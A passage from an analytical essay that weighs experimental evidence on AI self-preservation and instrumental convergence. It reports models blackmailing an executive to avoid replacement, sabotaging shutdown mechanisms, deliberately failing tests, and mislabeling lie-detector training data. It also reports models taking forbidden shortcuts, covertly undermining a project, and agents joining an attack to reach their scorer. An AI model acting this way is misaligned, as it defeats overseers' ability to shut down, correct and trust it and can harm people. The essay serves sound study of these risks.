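The phone, orangutan and toaster examples can't be developed in this way, because they concern whether a thing has inborn drives or can plan at all. Gallow's Sia and Tarsney's random agents have no evolutionary history, feelings or fear of death, but they still lean toward some choices over others because of the options they face. A critic therefore has to show that real AI systems would face different options or choose among them differently.

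## Whether AI systems have shown self-preservation nobody built in

LeCun and Zador claim that machines have no survival instinct unless someone builds one in. This was hard to test in 2019, because no AI system could understand a shutdown notice and do something about it. Language models working as agents can now do both. Since 2025, researchers have given many of them a chance to resist being shut down or replaced, and some have resisted, although no engineer set out to make them.

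There are at least four possible explanations:

1. **An instrumental goal.** The model resists because shutdown would stop it from achieving something else.
2. **Imitation.** The model has learned from text written by people, including stories about machines that fight for their lives.
3. **Confusion.** The model's instructions conflict, and it guesses wrong about which one matters more.
4. **A trained habit.** Training has rewarded finishing tasks so consistently that the model pushes past whatever interrupts it.

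They can overlap, but they predict somewhat different behavior.

| Explanation | Resistance should be more common when | It should disappear when |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental goal | Staying on helps the model reach its goal | Staying on makes no difference to the goal |
| Imitation | The situation resembles a story about a threatened machine | Training has taught the model a different role |
| Confusion | Instructions conflict | The instructions make clear which comes first |
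| Trained habit | A task is unfinished | The task is finished |

### Blackmail in a simulated company

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested 16 models from several companies in simulated workplaces. In the best-known scenario, a model reading company email learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless he stopped the shutdown.

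The models had a goal that replacement would interfere with, so the blackmail looked instrumental. But Anthropic also ran a version with no explicit goal, in which the replacement model had the same aims and performed better. Most models still resorted to blackmail. An agent that cares only about a goal has no reason to resist replacement by a more capable model with the same goal, so an instrumental goal explains this result poorly. A habit of finishing tasks explains it no better, since the successor would do the work. Some models wrote that they doubted the claim about shared aims, and others wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes.

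Imitation fits this version best. An affair, a secret and a deadline are familiar from thrillers, and blackmail is a predictable next step. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic has since come to a similar view, tracing the behavior to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Anthropic also says it has removed the behavior from newer models. The removal is good news but weak evidence about the cause, because training against a behavior can suppress it whatever produced it.

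*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from Anthropic's study that counts against the idea that the models were only playing along with an obvious test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being evaluated. But the researchers did not assign what the model believed, so the belief may not have caused the difference. A model playing a part in a story would also write as if the story were real.

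### Palisade's tests and the DeepMind reanalysis

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, ran a much simpler test in which a model worked through easy math problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. A reader of Human Progress quoted the results to Boudry. In more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the task. Some did so up to 97% of the time, despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

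This test had no villain or secret, so imitation of thrillers is a less obvious explanation. But the models were given conflicting instructions, to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown. A team at Google DeepMind rebuilt the test to see whether this conflict explained the resistance, and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
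|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing it takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown ordered only after the task is finished | 100% |

The team counted any other action, even looking at a file, as a failure to comply, so the 7% compliance rate does not mean that the model sabotaged the other 93% of runs. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

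The fourth version is strong evidence against a drive to survive. If Gemini had one, a warning that it was about to be wiped should have triggered it at least occasionally, but Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, which suggests a true failure rate below about 0.3%. The last version matches LeCun's first reply on Facebook, that a robot which has delivered the coffee will let you turn it off. The DeepMind team concluded that ambiguous instructions were a simpler explanation than an innate drive to survive. It also found that in a third of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply with the first version, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was a trick and part of the real puzzle.

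Palisade also tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but did not end it in most models, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*. When the DeepMind team tested Palisade's wording, it worked less well than the team's own. A developer who relies on instructions therefore has to find wording that works, and may not know in advance which wording will.

The reanalysis weakens the case for a survival drive more than the case for instrumental convergence. Suppose a model's goal is to follow its instructions. If it thinks the math takes priority, it has a reason to resist a shutdown that would interrupt it, but if it knows the shutdown takes priority, resisting would mean failing to follow its instructions. On this account, the model is confused about which goal to pursue and resists as a means to the one it settles on, so the explanation includes both confusion and an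 instrumental goal. One of Palisade's researchers has since said that both teams attribute the resistance largely to a tendency to try to finish the task, not to a general motive to survive.

The remaining dispute is over how reassuring this is. If a plain-English sentence can set a model's priorities, developers have a powerful safeguard that is easy to use. Some alignment researchers reply that an instruction about shutdown covers only one of the many unwanted behaviors that can help a model complete a task, and that developers can't list them all.

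### When breaking a rule is useful

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the risk. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behavior in real use.

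*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), a benchmark from May 2026, addresses some of these concerns. It tested ten models on seven ordinary office tasks, such as submitting an analysis before a computer went out of service. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as overriding a shutdown control or taking another team's budget. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The experimenters also varied the circumstances and ran each version 210 times.

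| Version | Runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| The same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| Success is critical and the agent's own existence is at stake | 1.4% |
| Rules are vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut allowed | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |

The agents misbehaved much more often when doing so helped with the task, but a threat to their existence made almost no difference. If the models had been imitating a threatened machine, the rate should have risen under threat, but it was slightly lower. Vague rules raised the rate, so confusion explains part of the result, but not most of it. In 83 of the 86 cases, the record clearly showed that the agent took a shortcut for the sake of the task. In 69 of those it had opened the relevant rules first, and in 74 it had tried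 the official procedure before the shortcut.

The experiment can't separate an instrumental goal from a habit of finishing tasks, because both predict that an agent will take a shortcut when nothing else works. Telling them apart would require obstacles unlike any the model met in training. A model acting from habit might fail there, but one that reasons about what gets in its way should still find the useful step. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their results don't confirm the instrumental convergence thesis, and they found no coherent plans against users.

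The results also support the skeptics in one respect. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none in 168 runs each. When the experimenters reran the blocked version of the three worst tasks with the Gemini models, a simple reminder of the policy cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4 in 18. Some developers have evidently built capable agents that seldom break such rules, at least on short tasks.

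### When the agent's own fate is at stake

Zhang and colleagues tested self-preservation more directly in November 2026. In their benchmark, a simulated person asks an agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down or report its own mistake. They count any behavior that prevents, delays or reverses the agent's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason. This behavior occurred in 26.4% of 6,944 runs with 15 models, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

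Some of this is debatable. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61%, but in 43% of its cases it had handed the decision back to the person. Zhang and colleagues classify this as delay because the person had delegated the decision, though many people would consider it polite. Their comparisons between similar scenarios are more informative than the overall rate.

| Behavior | When one thing is at stake | When another is |
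|---|---|---|
| Mislabeling deceptive transcripts used to train a lie detector | 21% if the detector will monitor the agent | 7% if it will monitor another agent or a person |
| Deliberately failing a short knowledge test | 24% if a high score means replacement and deletion | 5% if the score has no such consequence |
| Resisting an instruction to uninstall itself and delete its memory | 54% if the memory holds a clinic's only copy of some notes | 10% if it doesn't |
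| Resisting a cost cut | 51% if the cut removes the agent | 64% if it removes an ordinary tool |

In the first two comparisons, the agents behaved worse when the consequences fell on them. A habit of finishing tasks can't explain this, because they did the task badly on purpose. Confusion doesn't easily explain it either, since the work itself was the same. This is the best evidence so far that an agent's own fate can affect what it does, but it doesn't show why. An agent that deliberately fails a test to avoid deletion might be protecting a goal, or it might be imitating AIs in fiction.

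The other two comparisons count against self-preservation. An agent that won't erase a clinic's only notes is behaving like a conscientious employee, and one that defends an ordinary tool isn't protecting itself. An observer who saw only the refusal to uninstall could easily misread concern for patients as a wish to survive.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode in which the agent kept its data. The share of runs in which the agent resisted and cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which it resisted and cited the task stayed at 12%, so there seem to be two kinds of resistance with different causes. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, by contrast, found that existential stakes made no difference. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues asked agents to decide their own fate, while the earlier shortcuts mostly served a task.

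Other experiments fit none of the simple accounts of self-preservation. In a University of California study that Fortune (2026) reported in April, models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying the way people protect family and strangers. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 11 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined a simulated research project to which it had objected. A habit of finishing tasks would have produced the opposite behavior. But Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and adjusted the scenario as they went, so the figure is not an estimate of how often this would happen in actual use.

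### Two incidents outside the experimenters' control

Researchers designed all these situations to see what a model would do. Two reports from 2026 describe behavior that nobody had planned to study.

The first concerns the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents apart during a cybersecurity test, but about 1,200 of them communicated with one another and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research examined why 100 of the agents had joined. Of these, 97 wanted to learn about or gain access to the software that scored their work, and this was the main motive for about 60. METR used AI to sort the motives and had little time to check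 the results, so the numbers are rough.

This is instrumental behavior on a large scale. The agents learned about the scorer because it might help them pass, though nobody had asked them to. Sixty-six of the 100 also showed a broader interest in computing infrastructure or login credentials, which is close to the resource-seeking that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. But this behavior doesn't show that the agents sought resources for anything beyond the test, and a strongly trained habit of passing tests could have produced much of it.

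The agents treated their own survival quite differently. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs or ruin their chances, so that others could learn from the results. One wrote that sacrifice was rational because its prospects were already close to nil. Another called off a similar experiment because the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. An agent running low on computing budget passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more budget.

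These agents treated continuing to run as useful only while it served some purpose, as Bostrom's thesis predicts. They are more like Pinker's honeybee than like HAL. But many helped agents with different tasks, often writing about their "peers" and the "collective", which an agent that cared only about its own score would not have done. They may have been imitating human teamwork, or training may have rewarded cooperation. METR did not investigate how the behavior arose.

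The incident is also weaker evidence of indifference to shutdown than Boudry suggested. He said that nothing showed the agent resisting once the security team intervened. METR found that many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside ended their runs without warning. If so, they had no chance to resist. Some of the agents still running found that their access no longer worked, and one planned to wait until it came back. A reader of Boudry's essay made the opposite mistake by calling the attack "functional self-preservation", a description that METR's account of the motives gives little support.

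The second report is Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). It describes cases in which Claude took actions it should not have taken on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form or working around a limit on its access. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact.

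Anthropic lists four kinds of action, none of which involves Claude's own shutdown, replacement or retraining, so the report is not evidence of self-preservation. It does show an agent treating a restriction as an obstacle to a task. Claude could have been reasoning about means and ends, or it could have learned in training to keep trying until something worked. Telling these apart would require knowing whether Claude recognized the restriction as a rule and whether it would have stopped if clearly instructed to.

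### Boudry on role-play

Boudry begins his case for role-play by noting that the same models resist shutdown in one of Palisade's setups and comply in another. To him, this looks like "brittle, local policy-following" rather than a model defending an objective over time. He cites Séb Krier of Google, who says such behaviors are role-play that depends on context, not stable "properties inherent to models".

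Boudry is right that the study doesn't reveal a lasting wish to survive, and the DeepMind results support him. But he also said that the behavior looked more like role-play than "anything like what instrumental convergence predicts", and instrumental convergence predicts behavior that varies with context too. The coffee robot has a reason to resist shutdown before it delivers the coffee, but not afterward. The two explanations differ in which changes in context should matter. In the blackmail experiment, the drama of the scenario seems to have mattered, which favors Boudry's explanation. In *Instrumental Choices*, the behavior depended on whether the shortcut worked, which role-play doesn't explain nearly as well.

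He also compared the models to a chatbot that writes love letters without being in love. This is a fair point about feelings, but Palisade's result concerned actions. The reader who had cited the study made the good point that if a model is only playing a role when it blocks a shutdown, it is presumably also only playing a role when it answers a question correctly, yet we readily say that it aims at the right answer. Boudry later said that in the blackmail case nothing happened "beyond text generation". This was true of a simulated office, but agents' text can now run commands on real computers, as it did at Hugging Face. Boudry warns against giving such "hot mess" agents access to your computer or bank account, so he and his critics agree about much of the practical danger.

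Boudry's treatment of deception has a similar weakness. He argues that real deception requires a stake in the outcome, which living things have because their genes spread or die out. A deployed language model has no such stake, so he thinks it can produce only "the appearance of deception". By this definition, no deployed model could deceive anyone, whatever it did. Boudry can define the word this way, but a company that receives a false report from an AI agent has the same problem under either description.

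### Bengio on signs of self-preservation

Bengio reads the same experiments as a warning. He says in Landymore's *AI Godfather Warns That It’s Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation* that frontier models "already show signs of self-preservation in experimental settings today". He concludes that people must keep the ability to shut AI systems down, and that giving the systems legal rights could take that ability away.

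His statement is accurate as a description of behavior in experiments, and later work has strengthened it. It also doesn't depend on the instrumental explanation, since Bengio accepts that models can pick up self-preservation by imitating people. But "signs of self-preservation" covers everything from blackmail to a refusal to delete a clinic's notes, and readers may well take it to mean a wish to live. Landymore's article encourages that reading by reporting that Palisade had found evidence of "survival drives", although one of Palisade's researchers favors the explanation that the models were trying to finish their task.

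Bengio goes well beyond the evidence when he compares AI to an alien species that turns out to have "nefarious intentions for us", since none of these experiments showed hostility toward people in general. His practical conclusion still holds without the comparison, because an agent that blocks its own shutdown is a problem whatever its motive.

### Whether anyone named a test in advance

Andreessen asked his opponents what would falsify their hypothesis. The same question applies to the skeptics.

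LeCun and Zador's article implied that AI would not protect itself because it had not evolved. The experiments have refuted this if self-preservation means any tendency to prevent one's own shutdown, but not if it means a drive like an animal's. LeCun's later view that language models only imitate people makes this tendency unsurprising, since people protect themselves, but the article did not allow for AI acquiring it by imitation. On Facebook, he said the dispute would be worth having once there was a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies in the real world, but meeting that condition would not test whether his answer was right.

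Pinker's remark that nobody would buy a phone that cried when its battery ran down also implies a testable prediction, that developers will remove self-preserving behavior if it annoys people. Anthropic's work on blackmail fits this prediction well. But Zhang and colleagues found that in 35% of the cases they counted as self-preservation, the agent promised to take the required step and never took it, which customers are much less likely to notice than complaints.

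Boudry came closest to making a testable claim when he called today's models indifferent to shutdown. When the reader pressed the counterexample, he said "Fair enough" but asked whether the model really "cares" about staying on. This shifted his claim from behavior, which experiments can check, to motives, which they can check only indirectly. Since he accepts that imitation could become indistinguishable from the real thing, it is hard to see what a model could do to change his mind about its motives.

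Narayanan and Kapoor compare catastrophic misalignment to an asteroid, which commits them to taking new evidence seriously. But astronomers agree on how to use each new observation to narrow their estimate of an asteroid's path, while there is no agreed way to turn a 26.4% rate of resistance in simulated offices into a probability of catastrophe.

Proponents have a similar difficulty. Their strongest argument concerns a system that behaves well during testing, so they can read a low rate of resistance as either safety or concealment. One check by Zhang and colleagues helps a little. When the researchers told agents outright that they were being evaluated, the rate of self-preservation fell only from 68% to 60%. Agents skilled at hiding such behavior should have hidden far more of it.
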